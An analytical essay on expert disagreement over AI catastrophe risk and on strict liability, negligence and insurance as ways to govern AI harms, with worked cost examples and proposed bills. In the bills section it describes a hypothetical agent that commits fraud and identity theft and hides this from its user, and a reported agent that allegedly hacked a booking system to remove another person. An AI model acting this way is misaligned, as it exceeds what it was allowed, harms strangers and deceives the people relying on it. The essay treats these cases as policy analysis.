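Advocates of a halt usually start from the probability of catastrophe. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites estimates of 20% from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and 10–25% from Dario Amodei. Neither figure alone justifies a halt. The advocate must also believe that less restrictive precautions would leave too much of the risk in place, and that a halt would be obeyed. Someone who accepted the 20% estimate but thought good testing could remove nearly all of the risk should prefer testing.

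David Sacks opposes an approval agency mainly because he thinks it would put America's lead over China at risk. He also argues that an American rule removes less risk if a Chinese company would build the same system anyway. He could come to see AI as considerably more dangerous and still oppose the agency.

People who doubt that AI will wipe out humanity need not oppose rules either. Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* dismisses the extinction scenario and warns that hampering AI could deprive us of new vaccines and other defences. Yet it also calls for independent experts to test and approve at least the more powerful systems, which more ordinary harms are enough to justify.

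Surveys have concentrated on probability and pace, but Saeri and colleagues also asked the experts in their Delphi study to imagine that governments and companies made "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" against AI risks. The experts' average estimate of the chance of a catastrophe from dangerous capabilities then fell from 21.5% to about 12%, nearly as large a reduction as the basic precautions achieve in the example. But the experts may have imagined very different policies, because the researchers deliberately kept the description brief. Calling the efforts "cost-effective" also assumes an answer to the dispute about cost. The researchers did not ask which precautions would work or what they would cost, both of which a legislature needs to know.

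### Normal technology or superhuman AI

The best-known case for expecting slower change is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. It compares AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to transform society. They distinguish between improving AI methods, building useful applications and adopting those applications. A model may improve in months, but a hospital then has to buy a product, reorganise its work and satisfy its regulators. Narayanan and Kapoor also think people can keep control of AI without drastic policies, and they decline to put a probability on catastrophe.

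Slow adoption offers little protection against criminals, who can misuse a new model the day it appears. Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, accept this and argue that the risk from misuse depends instead on whether a new ability helps attackers more than defenders, and on how well society has prepared. They want governments to invest heavily in resilience, the capacity to withstand attacks and recover from them. Otherwise, they warn, events may force governments into restrictions on AI that are more onerous and less effective.

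Their opposition to drastic rules depends less on a low estimate of the danger than on the benefits and harms they expect from such rules. They argue that drastic rules meant to control a superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. This argument could be wrong even if they are right about slow adoption, because defenders may not prepare in time.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects much faster change. One milestone it forecasts is the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. Adoption would hardly slow the process, because the companies building AI would be the ones using it. Once AI can also do AI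 research, each generation of models could help create a more powerful one. Common Dreams' *Facing Up to the Existential Risk of Unaligned AI* reports that Jacob Coxon, the former Anthropic researcher, told CNN that the danger could rise sharply as soon as 2027 or 2028 for this reason.

Anyone who holds this view has reason to want strong measures before the process starts. According to Transformer's *AI-driven inflation is a political opportunity*, the group's plan is for the United States and China to negotiate a pause in training frontier models until researchers have made enough progress on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want.

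Both camps can fit the same result into their views. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that in November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics. He had worked on it with the company's Claude model. People who expect superhuman AI soon see this as strong evidence that AI can do research of the highest order. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that a proof can succeed without being adopted by a hospital or approved by a regulator.

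Evidence about AI's ability to do AI research would be more useful, because the faster forecast depends directly on that ability. In an August 2026 essay, included in their list *At a glance*, Narayanan and Kapoor argued from two early case studies that AI agents could not yet do open-ended AI research. That finding won't stay useful for long, because the other camp's claim is about what future agents will be able to do.

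### Why the disagreement persists

Discussion has not narrowed the disagreement much. AI experts and superforecasters debated for months in the 2022 tournament and still ended up far apart, as the table above shows. The Forecasting Research Institute then brought together 22 people chosen because they disagreed. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. The institute defined existential catastrophe as human extinction, or a collapse of the population or economy to a tiny fraction of today's level for at least a million years.

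Neither group moved far towards the other. They looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and might change their minds, but the answer to even one of the best would, on average, narrow the gap by only about one percentage point. Their forecasts were much closer for a broader set of severe harms over the next thousand years, to which the worried group gave a 40% probability and the sceptics 30%. Much of their dispute was about when AI would cause harm and how bad it would be, rather than whether it was dangerous.

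Experts continue to disagree partly because they lack past events to study. The FBI recorded nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime in 2025, double the figure for 2022, so forecasters can start from a shared number and argue about growth. No such record exists for AI systems that escape human control. Saeri and colleagues found more disagreement about risks without such a record than about risks with one. With so little data, forecasters rely on their general views of how technology develops, which a single new event rarely overturns.

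Evidence also arrives too late. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2025), in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, explain why they had to update an international review of AI safety within its first year. Experts have often been slow to foresee new abilities. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), AI researchers in mid-2022 thought AI was years away from writing a high-school history essay, and ChatGPT came out a few months later. This is a good reason to distrust forecasts of slow progress. It is weaker evidence about forecasts of harm, because a person can underestimate what AI will be able to do and still overestimate the damage.

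Some forecasts also include a guess about how governments will respond. Members of the 2026 panel disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt governments to act before a larger one occurred. A forecaster who expects governments to act will give a lower probability of catastrophe, so a legislator who cites that number as a reason to do nothing has misread it. Williams's 70%, by contrast, assumes that governments and companies do not act.

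Many apparent disagreements about facts are really about values. Prakash Narayanan rules out doom by 2050, but he also gives a 5% chance that by then every human body will have been discarded for a silicon substrate, which many people would call doom. The Delphi study likewise had to put authoritarian rule over the world and a million deaths on the same level of its scale, although Saeri and colleagues concede that such rule might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths. They expect better evidence to settle much of the disagreement about who is exposed to AI risks, but not the disagreement about who is responsible for preventing harm, which they consider largely a matter of values.

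### Whether the gap narrowed in 2026

Experts and superforecasters have moved closer together on AI's general importance. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares answers that the same people gave nine months apart. They rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale on which credit cards score 7 and electricity scores 8. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which roughly halved the gap between them. But the scale measures only the size of AI's impact, which could be good or harmful.

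The gap over timing remained wide. In the spring of 2026, the panel's median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) existed and, if so, a median year of 2050. AGI here meant an affordable commercial system that could outperform 90% of professionals on nearly all the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical job. That is a much higher bar than automating software engineering, so the panel's 2050 and Kokotajlo's 2028 conflict less than they seem to. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) mentions a long-standing tendency to place AGI about 15 to 25 years ahead, and the panel's answer fits that pattern.

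Some of the panel's near-term forecasts were already looking too cautious. Its experts predicted that by the end of 2026 the best model would complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a human 3.4 hours. On May 8, while the survey was still open, the testing organisation METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes. The AI Futures Project again shortened its timelines slightly in its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). If both groups keep moving their dates earlier in response to new evidence, they could still disagree as much as they do now.

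American officials became willing to do more about AI risk. In June, President Trump signed an order creating a voluntary system for evaluating frontier models, as Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* reports. Sacks had rejected an antitrust waiver for safety talks, but that autumn the major technology leaders signed a White House accord that encouraged the labs to meet and agree on safety standards. Mowshowitz notes in *AI #188* that the accord was only "morally binding". Officials could take these steps without believing that AI threatens human extinction. The break-in at Hugging Face and Mythos's hacking ability had made smaller harms easier to see, and experts already thought those harms likely.

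Other politicians moved much further. After Meta's AI chief warned in November that superintelligence was arriving, Representative Yassamin Ansari called for Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, according to Common Dreams. More people in Washington now accept that AI needs some safety policy, but their proposals differ more than before.

### What a shared estimate would leave open

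A legislature that adopted the median of a good survey as its working estimate would still have to predict what its rule would do. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* explains why that is harder than predicting an event. Suppose forecasters expect more AI accidents in countries with strict rules. If this is because frightening incidents lead countries to pass strict rules, the forecast is correct but doesn't show whether the rules help. AI forecasters now match or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, but when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier on conditional questions ("if this happens, how likely is that?"), they did significantly worse.

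Even with perfect forecasts, legislators could disagree about rules because their values differ. Two legislators might agree that the accident in the example has a 1% chance of happening, and on what each set of precautions costs and achieves. Moving from basic to extensive precautions costs another $10 million and removes another $4 million of expected harm. One legislator counts a dollar of harm to strangers the same as a dollar of the developer's costs, so she votes against the move. The other thinks harm to people who never agreed to the risk should count three times as much, so he values the move at $12 million and votes for it. Weil thinks a rule needs agreement on both the size of the risk and how much is worth spending to reduce it, and a survey of experts can help only with the first.

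## How strict liability turns realised harm into an incentive

Gabriel Weil thinks legislators don't need to estimate the risk under strict liability, because a developer that would have to pay for an accident has its own reason to work out how likely one is. In a simple model with some strong assumptions, he is right.

### Weil's argument

On Weil's account, damages follow proven injuries, so a developer's costs grow with the danger even if no official ever measures it.

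When harms are small and frequent, a developer can see its liability in the claims it receives. If its agents wreck a hundred companies' files in a year, it has a hundred claims against it. But if each developer had a 1% chance of causing the $1 billion accident in the example, about 99 out of 100 would never face a suit over it, so the incentive has to come from what they expect to pay.

Weil also wants to make use of what companies know. A rule's drafters have to name a precaution, whereas a developer facing liability can choose whatever works. His examples include changing a system's basic design, spending more on alignment research, attacking the model in tests to find its faults, and using it widely inside the company before release. Suppose an engineer finds a $1 million fix that works as well as the $2 million basic precautions. A developer facing strict liability would switch to it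 at once. If a statute required the basic precautions, the developer would have to keep paying for them until the legislature amended the statute.

The incentive also continues after release. Suppose a developer takes the basic precautions because it thinks the starting probability is 1%, and then discovers a fault that raises it to 5%. Spending another $10 million on extensive precautions would now save the developer $20 million in expected damages. A developer that had only complied with a rule or obtained an approval would have less reason to act. Weil says approval systems provide "limited ongoing incentives", which is fair, although an agency can demand reports after release and withdraw its approval.

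Weil's other main point is that liability protects third parties, who have no custom to withdraw.

He also thinks strict liability avoids most of the trouble that Kevin Frazier expects from fifty different state laws. A rule in one state may require a test that another state doesn't, but strict liability requires no particular action anywhere. The developer has to make its system safe enough to justify the damages it may owe. That would be true if every state adopted the same form of strict liability, but the state bills described below differ over who can sue and for what.

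### The developer's calculation

Let *x* be the precaution a developer chooses, *c(x)* its cost, *p(x)* the probability of an accident once the developer has taken it, and *H* the harm. A developer that must pay for all the harm it causes will choose the *x* that minimises

*c(x) + p(x)H*

This is also the total cost to society, since the precautions cost *c(x)* and the victims' expected loss is *p(x)H*. A developer that minimises its own costs therefore minimises society's too, even if it doesn't care about the victims. If it can adjust its precautions gradually, it will keep spending until another dollar prevents only a dollar of expected harm.

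In the example, a developer that knows the starting probability is 0.1% expects to pay $1 million in damages if it does nothing, so it won't spend $2 million on basic precautions. At 1% it chooses the basic precautions, for a total expected cost of $7 million, and at 5% the extensive ones, for $17 million. It makes the right choice each time without an official having to decide which probability is correct.

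The developer must know the probability of an accident, though, and will choose badly if its estimate is wrong. It must also be able to pay $1 billion, and victims must be able to prove that its system caused the accident.

The model doesn't remove the value judgement either. Ordinary damages count a dollar of harm to a stranger as a dollar. The legislator who thought such harm should count three times as much would want the developer to take extensive precautions at 1%, but strict liability would lead it to take only the basic ones. For the developer to take the extensive ones, courts would need to award three times the victims' loss.

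### Why negligence needs a probability

To find a developer negligent, a court must decide what reasonable care was. One way is to ask whether a precaution would have cost less than the expected harm it would have prevented. The basic precautions cost $2 million. They prevent $25 million of expected harm if the probability of harm without them is 5%, but only $0.5 million if it is 0.1%. Under this test, a court must choose a probability before it can decide whether a developer was careless to skip them.

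The next table shows what happens if the court and the developer disagree. It assumes that the developer knows the true probability, can predict what the court will require, and pays for the whole accident if it takes less than the required care. Each cell gives the developer's choice and how much more that choice costs society than the best one.

| What the court believes and requires | True probability 0.1% | True probability 1% | True probability 5% |
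|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1%, so no precautions | None, $0 | None, $3m | None, $33m |
| 1%, so basic precautions | None, $0 | Basic, $0 | Basic, $10m |
| 5%, so extensive precautions | None, $0 | Basic, $0 | Extensive, $0 |

In this example, all the losses come from courts that require too little. If the court requires only basic precautions, a developer that knows the danger is 5% can take those, owe nothing and leave the victims with $25 million of expected harm. A court that requires too much causes no loss, because the developer can ignore the standard and risk having to pay damages. If the danger is 1%, the developer would rather spend $2 million on precautions and expect to pay $5 million in damages than spend $12 million on precautions to avoid liability. A prescriptive rule with effective penalties would not give it that option.

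Excessive standards can still be wasteful. If extensive precautions cost $6.5 million, the developer in that case would take them to avoid paying damages, although society would be $0.5 million better off with basic precautions.

Weil expects courts to ask only whether a company followed established safety practices, a standard that would often fall in one of the table's upper rows. But even a modest standard can achieve a lot. If the true probability is 5%, moving from no precautions to basic ones saves society $23 million of the $33 million at stake. Ryan Calo doubts that American courts would impose strict liability on AI makers, but he told Axios that negligence liability could still push companies towards stronger testing and controls, much as it has in computer security.

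### How much AI, as well as how carefully

A company can reduce accidents by being more careful or by doing less of the dangerous activity. Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, shows that negligence gives a good incentive only for care. He gives the example of taxi drivers who sometimes hit pedestrians. Under negligence, careful drivers owe nothing, so competitive fares don't include the cost of pedestrians' injuries. Passengers then take too many rides, and taxis hit too many people. Under strict liability, fares rise by the expected cost of the injuries, and people take fewer rides.

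An AI developer that harms strangers is in much the same position. Suppose the true probability is 1%, the developer has already taken basic precautions, and each new customer adds 0.5 percentage points to the chance of the $1 billion accident, or $5 million of expected harm. If a sale would earn $3 million in profit, a developer that owes nothing under negligence will make the sale, leaving society $2 million worse off. Under strict liability, the developer would turn the customer away or charge at least $2 million more.

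Strict liability also affects the decision whether to build a system at all. Weil complains that courts applying negligence won't ask whether a company should have built its system. Under strict liability they don't need to, because the company has to consider the expected damages before it starts.

Shavell's result is less favourable to strict liability when victims can also prevent accidents, because someone who receives full compensation has less reason to be careful. Courts can solve part of the problem by reducing or refusing payment to careless victims, but this doesn't make a careful pedestrian walk less. Shavell proves that no liability rule based on the harm and each side's care can lead both sides to choose the right amounts of care and activity, because each side would have to bear the whole loss.

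A company that could recover every loss from a hack would have less reason to limit the sensitive data it keeps online. Strict liability is still the better choice if restraining the developer's activity matters more than restraining the victim's. That seems likely for an agent that can attack thousands of organisations, and less obvious for one that makes mistakes in transactions the other side could easily check.

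### Benefits that go to other people

Strict liability makes a developer pay for the harm it does to others, even though it isn't paid for all the good it does them. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Yale Journal on Regulation, 2026), Ramakrishnan gives this as one reason to prefer negligence. A general-purpose model may help with research, software and medicine in ways its developer can't charge for. A court applying negligence can consider those benefits when deciding whether the developer acted reasonably, but under strict liability they don't affect what the developer owes.

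Suppose an AI system would produce $100 million of benefits, of which its developer could collect $15 million, and the starting probability of an accident is 5%. Extensive precautions would cost $12 million and leave $5 million of expected damages. Under strict liability the developer would have to pay for both, a total of $17 million, so it won't release the system, and society loses a net benefit of $83 million. Under negligence the developer pays only for the precautions, owes nothing if there is an accident, and makes $3 million. The system reaches the public, but only because potential victims bear the $5 million of expected harm without compensation.

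Weil had answered a more general version of this objection in 2025. He thinks concerns that liability will discourage innovation are overstated, because if AI is as promising as its supporters believe, companies will still have very strong reasons to invest in it after paying for the harm it causes. He compares AI to electricity and steel, whose producers should pay for their pollution even though their products are useful.

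In the example, his reply works for most developers. Strict liability changes the decision only if the developer can collect between $12 million and $17 million. Below $12 million it wouldn't release the system under negligence either, and above $17 million the system is profitable under both rules. But if the accident were a hundred times larger, at $100 billion, the range would run from $12 million to $512 million. A developer that could collect only $400 million could then withhold a system worth $1 billion to the public. Ramakrishnan's objection is therefore strongest for models that could cause a catastrophe and whose benefits mostly go to people who don't pay for them.

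A government could keep strict liability and pay developers separately for those wider benefits, for example through research grants. Someone would then have to estimate the benefits, as a negligence court would, and strict liability on its own avoids that estimate only because it leaves the benefits out.

Ramakrishnan would also make negligence stricter. If a model did something closely resembling a serious human wrong, he would let the victim's case go to a jury without further evidence of what the developer did wrong. He doesn't think tort law is enough, though, and also calls for regulation before harm.

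### What the bills would do

Legislators have turned the idea into several quite different proposals. The table draws on BillTrack50's *RI S0358* (2025), Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) and Legal 500's *New Jersey Bill Would Treat AI Chatbots As Products* (2026). For the CLAIM Act, it uses Stanciuc's *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (2026) and Wu's *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (2026). The trigger for Rhode Island's bill follows Weil's account.

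| Proposal | What makes the company liable | Whose injuries count | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rhode Island SB 358 | The AI's conduct would be a tort if a human did it, and neither the user nor a firm that modified the model intended it or could reasonably have foreseen it | Non-users | Introduced February 2025; dead by June 2025 |
| Future of Life Institute model bill | A frontier model causes at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion of property damage or significant disruption of critical infrastructure | Anyone's | Published in July 2026 for legislatures to use |
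| New Jersey A5607 | Any injury from using a chatbot | Users | Introduced October 5, 2026; in the Assembly Appropriations Committee as of November 10 |
| CLAIM Act | An AI agent causes harm, even if its developer took reasonable care | Third parties | Draft released in October 2026 |

Weil, who helped design Rhode Island's SB 358, imagines a user who tells an AI agent to start a profitable internet business. The agent decides that the easiest way is to send fraudulent emails and steal people's identities, and it hides this from the user. Under current law, the victims would have to identify a precaution that the developer should have taken and that would have prevented the theft, and there may not be one. Under SB 358, they could recover from the developer by showing that the agent's conduct would be a tort if a human did it and that neither the user nor anyone else between the developer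 and the victims was to blame.

Many torts, including fraud, depend on what the wrongdoer knew or intended. For these torts, the bill lets a judge or jury draw the same inference about an AI that they would draw about a human who behaved the same way. The developer could try to rebut the inference, but not by arguing that AI systems have no mental states.

A case reported by Axios shows where disputes would arise under a law like SB 358. An Australian asked his AI agent to get him into a sold-out fitness class, and the agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed someone else. The person who lost their place could probably show that a human hacker would be liable, but the developer could reply that a user who asks for a place in a full class should expect something improper.

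SB 358 was also less strict than the liability assumed in the model of the developer's calculation. Its companion bill, the Rhode Island General Assembly's *H 5224* (2025), excused the developer if the AI had met the standard of care for humans doing the same job. A developer would therefore not pay for accidents that a careful human might also have caused. The advantage is that a court could judge the AI's behaviour by familiar standards, such as how a competent bookkeeper handles a client's money, without estimating how dangerous the model seemed before release. The standard would be much harder to apply to tasks that no human performs.

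The Rhode Island Business Coalition (2025), whose members employ about 231,000 people, opposed the House bill. A Senate committee held SB 358 for further study in March 2025 (FastDemocracy, *SB 358*, 2025), and the bill went no further. In February 2026, representatives introduced another bill on liability for AI injuries, *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure* (Rhode Island General Assembly, 2026), which went to the House Judiciary Committee.

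The CLAIM Act, a draft bill released by Lori Trahan, who also co-wrote the FRONTIER Act, would bring a similar idea to federal law. Stanciuc recounts Weil's warning that an AI agent might do something for which a person would be prosecuted, but current law would hold nobody responsible. One reason is that the main federal hacking law requires proof of intent.

Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy propose liability based on fault instead. Their AI Agent Accountability Act would make a developer liable if it knew, or had reason to know, that its agent could hack and it failed to implement reasonable safeguards, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*. The bill adds criminal penalties, but a court would still have to decide which safeguards were reasonable.

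New Jersey's bill protects users, whom Weil thinks the market already protects to some extent. Shavell's analysis offers a better justification for protecting them. Customers who know how risky a product is will allow for that when they buy, but those who underestimate the risk will buy too much. If the seller must pay for every injury, the price includes the expected cost of injuries, and customers needn't estimate the risk themselves. Users of a chatbot that encourages self-harm may well underestimate the danger. Shavell notes, however, that this argument applies only to losses that money can compensate.

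A5607 is also broad. New Jersey's current product-liability law requires a victim to prove a defect in the product's manufacture, design or warnings. Legal 500 notes that the bill doesn't mention defects, and that its definition of a provider could include any business with a customer-service chatbot on its website. A shop can do little to make the underlying model safer, so holding it liable for the model's failures may affect whether it offers a chatbot more than how safe the chatbot is.

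The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, takes the opposite approach in a model bill that would make only frontier developers strictly liable, exempt the businesses that deploy their models, and void contracts that pass the cost on to others. The bill counts harm from a single event or over any 12 months, so a series of $900 million accidents could qualify, although it would not meet the FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk. If only one such accident happened in a year, the bill would not cover it, and the victims would have to rely on existing law. Developers are also least likely to be able to pay for the harms that the bill does cover.

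### Evidence on care and innovation

The best-studied form of strict liability is workers' compensation, which makes employers pay for injuries at work regardless of fault. In *Promoting Safety through Workers' Compensation*, Michael Moore and Kip Viscusi (1989) used differences in benefits between American states to estimate the system's effect on deaths at work. They concluded that the death rate would be more than a fifth higher without it.

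That compares workers' compensation with no such system, whereas Weil's argument is about strict liability and negligence. American states switched from negligence to strict liability for workplace accidents in the early twentieth century. James Chelius (1976), in *Liability for Industrial Accidents*, found that deaths from machinery fell after the change. Price Fishback (1987), in *Liability Rules and Accident Prevention in the Workplace*, found that deaths in coal mines rose. Miners worked largely unsupervised, so employers could do little to make them careful, and better compensation may have weakened the miners' own incentive to be careful. This fits Shavell's warning about accidents that victims can help to prevent. Strangers harmed by an AI system usually have much less control over the risk than a miner did, so the machinery result is more relevant to AI.

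More recent evidence comes from hazardous waste. Federal law makes companies strictly liable for cleaning up the sites they pollute, but a 1998 Supreme Court decision made it harder to charge parent companies for their subsidiaries' sites. In *The Limits of Limited Liability*, Pat Akey and Ian Appel (2021) compared subsidiaries whose parents gained protection with others that the decision affected less. Toxic emissions from the first group rose by 5% to 9% relative to the second. The weaker liability led subsidiaries to take less care over pollution control rather than to produce more.

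The evidence on innovation is also mixed. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* warns that tort liability could bring the software industry's dynamism to a "dramatic halt", since software makers have so far faced very little of it. Viscusi and Moore (1993) studied manufacturers in *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation*. At low and moderate levels, higher liability costs were associated with more research and more new products, perhaps because companies were looking for safer designs. The relationship turned negative only at very high levels. Liability raised research spending relative to sales by about 15% for the average firm in the sample.

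Medical implants show how liability can seriously harm innovation. Around 1990, after the maker of a faulty jaw implant went bankrupt, patients sued DuPont, which had supplied a few cents' worth of material for each implant. Large suppliers then stopped selling to implant makers. In *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?*, Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo (2022) compared patents for implants with patents for other medical devices and found that implant patents fell by roughly a third. The suppliers' own patenting of these materials did not fall significantly.

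This is close to the situation Ramakrishnan worries about, because the suppliers earned almost nothing from implants and faced large potential costs. A frontier developer that charges for its models has much more to lose by leaving the market. Developers that give away their models' weights, the numbers that let anyone run a copy, are more like DuPont. The Future of Life Institute's bill would make them liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes for five years after release, even if someone else had modified the model. Some would probably stop releasing weights, and whether that would be a good result depends on whether the models are mostly useful or as dangerous as the bill's drafters believe.

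## Whose estimate of the risk counts under liability

Under strict liability, the legislature can leave the developer to estimate whether the chance of the $1 billion accident is 0.1%, 1% or 5%, though the developer may be wrong.

Suppose the developer believes the risk is 0.1% when it is actually 5%. It takes no precautions, so society loses $33 million, the same as it would with no law. In this example, any mistake about the probability costs society as much when a developer makes it as when a legislature does.

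Liability still changes who pays. After the accident, the developer owes its victims $1 billion, whereas with no law they would get nothing. Small errors in the developer's estimate may also do no harm. The developer takes extensive precautions whenever its estimate is above 2.5%, so it makes the right choice even if it believes the risk is 3% when it is actually 5%.

The developer trained and tested the system, so it usually knows more about the system than a legislator does. That is a good reason to trust the developer's estimate of the risk of common faults, but a weaker reason to trust its estimate for a rare catastrophe, where specialists with much the same evidence give very different probabilities.

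### The most optimistic developer goes furthest

When several companies can build the same system, the lowest estimate of the risk matters more than the average one. Suppose the true probability of harm is 5%, and three developers could each earn $15 million from a release. The first estimates the probability correctly, expects costs of $17 million and keeps its system off the market. The second believes it is 1%, expects costs of $7 million and releases its system with basic precautions. The third believes it is 0.1%, expects costs of $1 million and releases its system with no precautions. Because the third developer expects to pay so little, it can also charge less than its rivals and may win most of the customers.

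Philosophers call a version of this problem the unilateralist's curse. If any member of a group can act alone, a larger group is more likely to contain someone who acts by mistake, even if everyone means well. For example, if each developer independently had a 10% chance of badly underestimating the danger, the chance that at least one did so would be 41% with five developers and 65% with ten. Real developers read the same research, so their errors are correlated. The number of developers therefore matters less, but they are more likely to all be wrong together.

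Cristian Trout, who works for a company that insures AI products, applies this idea to AI in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) and argues that competition makes matters worse. A developer will attract customers by stopping its chatbot from inventing facts but gets little commercial benefit from preventing a rare catastrophe. A start-up that is losing money also has to grow before its investors lose patience, so it may worry more about falling behind a rival than about a lawsuit that will probably never come. Trout adds that founders of young companies are often overconfident.

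His evidence includes reports of rushed safety tests and OpenAI's decision to disband the team working on how to control superhuman AI. This suggests that companies neglect catastrophic risks, but doesn't show that they underestimate them. Dario Amodei, for example, thinks the danger is high, but his company, Anthropic, still builds frontier models. A company may take the danger seriously and build such models because it expects a less careful rival to build them anyway.

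A prescriptive rule limits how much harm an optimistic developer can do. If every developer had to take basic precautions, the one that put the risk at 0.1% would have to take them too, and the loss would fall from $33 million to $10 million.

### Weil's answer

In *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), the podcaster Daniel Filan objected that Weil's proposal assumes companies know roughly how dangerous their systems are and need a stronger reason to care. He asked what happens if companies disagree about the danger.

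Weil called this a fair criticism of liability on its own. He said companies whose staff worry about extinction would become more careful, but Meta might not, because Yann LeCun, then its chief AI scientist, didn't really believe in the risk. Weil's solution is compulsory liability insurance. A developer would have to persuade an insurer that its system was safe enough to cover. Weil expects insurers to be much more cautious than developers, since they lose money if they underestimate a risk.

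Filan replied that insurers might not know what to avoid either, and that juries would struggle to set damages when experts disagreed so much. Weil accepted that his scheme would be hard to apply precisely, but thought a rough version would still reduce the risk. He also argued that writing prescriptive rules takes more knowledge, because it requires knowing both how large the risk is and what to do about it. He doubted that Congress knew better than the developers.

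Weil is right about what the government needs to know. But under liability, the developer or its insurer still has to work out which precautions are worth taking. His argument therefore depends on them judging this better than the officials who would otherwise write the rules. He concedes that if a system looks safe on all the evidence anyone could have and then turns out to be catastrophic, no policy short of a ban would have helped.

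Insurance is also hard to reconcile with another of Weil's arguments. He told Filan that a tax on dangerous AI systems would work badly because nobody can yet assess how risky a system is when its developer releases it. An insurer that sets a premium before release has to make the same assessment. It has a stronger incentive than a tax official to assess the risk correctly, but it may not have better evidence.

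### Accident law when the probability is unknown

Economists call a risk ambiguous if people don't know its probability. The risk that a new AI model will cause a disaster is ambiguous, unlike the risk of losing a bet on the roll of a fair die.

Joshua Teitelbaum (2007), in *A Unilateral Accident Model Under Ambiguity*, studied an injurer who has an estimate of the probability of an accident but doesn't fully trust it. An optimistic injurer gives extra weight to the best outcome and generally takes less care as ambiguity grows, while a pessimistic one gives extra weight to the worst and generally takes more. Neither strict liability nor negligence reliably produces the right amount of care, but Teitelbaum finds that ambiguity distorts care less under negligence. The economist Luigi Franzoni (2015), in *Optimal liability design under risk and ambiguity*, explains that this is because an injurer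 under strict liability must decide exactly how much care to take, while under negligence it only has to decide whether to meet the court's standard.

The AI example shows a similar effect. Under strict liability, a developer that takes basic precautions still expects to pay half the damages it would pay without them. If a negligence court requires only basic precautions, taking them removes the liability, so a developer will take them at a lower estimate of the danger than under strict liability. The table shows how high its estimate must be before it takes each set of precautions. The last column assumes that courts award damages of five times the harm.

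| Precautions | Strict liability | Negligence, if the court requires these precautions | Strict liability with fivefold damages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | Above 0.4% | Above 0.2% | Above 0.08% |
| Extensive | Above 2.5% | Above 2% | Above 0.5% |

A negligence rule helps a little, but not with a developer that puts the risk at 0.1%. Such a developer would rather risk a $1 billion judgment than spend $2 million to avoid it. The court also needs its own estimate of the danger. Teitelbaum avoids this problem by assuming that ambiguity doesn't affect the court.

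Victims can sometimes take precautions too. Chakravarty and Kelsey (2016) allow for this in *Ambiguity and Accident Law* and still find that negligence is likely to do better under ambiguity. They propose adding punitive damages, which are damages above the victim's loss.

Franzoni (2017), in *Liability law under scientific uncertainty*, treats ambiguity as a burden that people reasonably dislike, and asks who should carry it. His 2015 paper assumes that both sides' estimates are right on average. It approximates the cost of uncertainty to someone who may lose an amount *L* as

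½ (*ρσ*²ₚ + *θσ*²ᵤ) *L*²

Here *ρ* measures how much the person dislikes risk and *θ* how much they dislike ambiguity. The term *σ*²ₚ is the variance from not knowing whether the accident will happen, and equals *p*(1 − *p*) for an average probability *p*. The term *σ*²ᵤ measures how widely the person's estimates of the probability are spread. It is zero for someone who is sure the probability is 1% and positive for someone who thinks 0.1% and 1.9% are equally likely, although the average is 1% in both cases.

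Strict liability does better in this model if the expression in brackets is smaller for the injurer than for the victim. That may be true of a large company with good data and plenty of money. But the uncertainty cost rises with the square of the loss, so dividing a loss equally among *n* similar victims divides the total uncertainty cost by *n*. Franzoni finds that if there are enough victims, negligence does better however much they dislike uncertainty, because each bears only a small loss. Negligence would therefore suit an AI accident that cost a million people $1,000 each better than one that ruined a few hundred businesses.

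In real disputes about AI, the two sides differ in their average estimates of the risk. Franzoni (2024), in *Efficient liability law when parties genuinely disagree*, models an injurer and potential victims who hold different beliefs about the probability of harm. Under strict liability, the injurer chooses precautions based on its own belief. Under negligence, the court should base its standard of care on the potential victims' belief, since they bear the loss if the injurer meets that standard. If the injurer is always the more optimistic side, the best rule is strict liability with damages above the harm.

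This is because such damages work like a bargain between people who disagree. If no precautions are taken, a promise to pay $1 billion after an accident is worth $50 million to someone who puts the chance of an accident at 5%, but a developer that puts it at 0.1% expects to pay only $1 million. By their own estimates, both sides can gain from a larger promise. Franzoni suggests that this arrangement could suit new AI products, since consumers may reasonably be more sceptical of them than their makers are.

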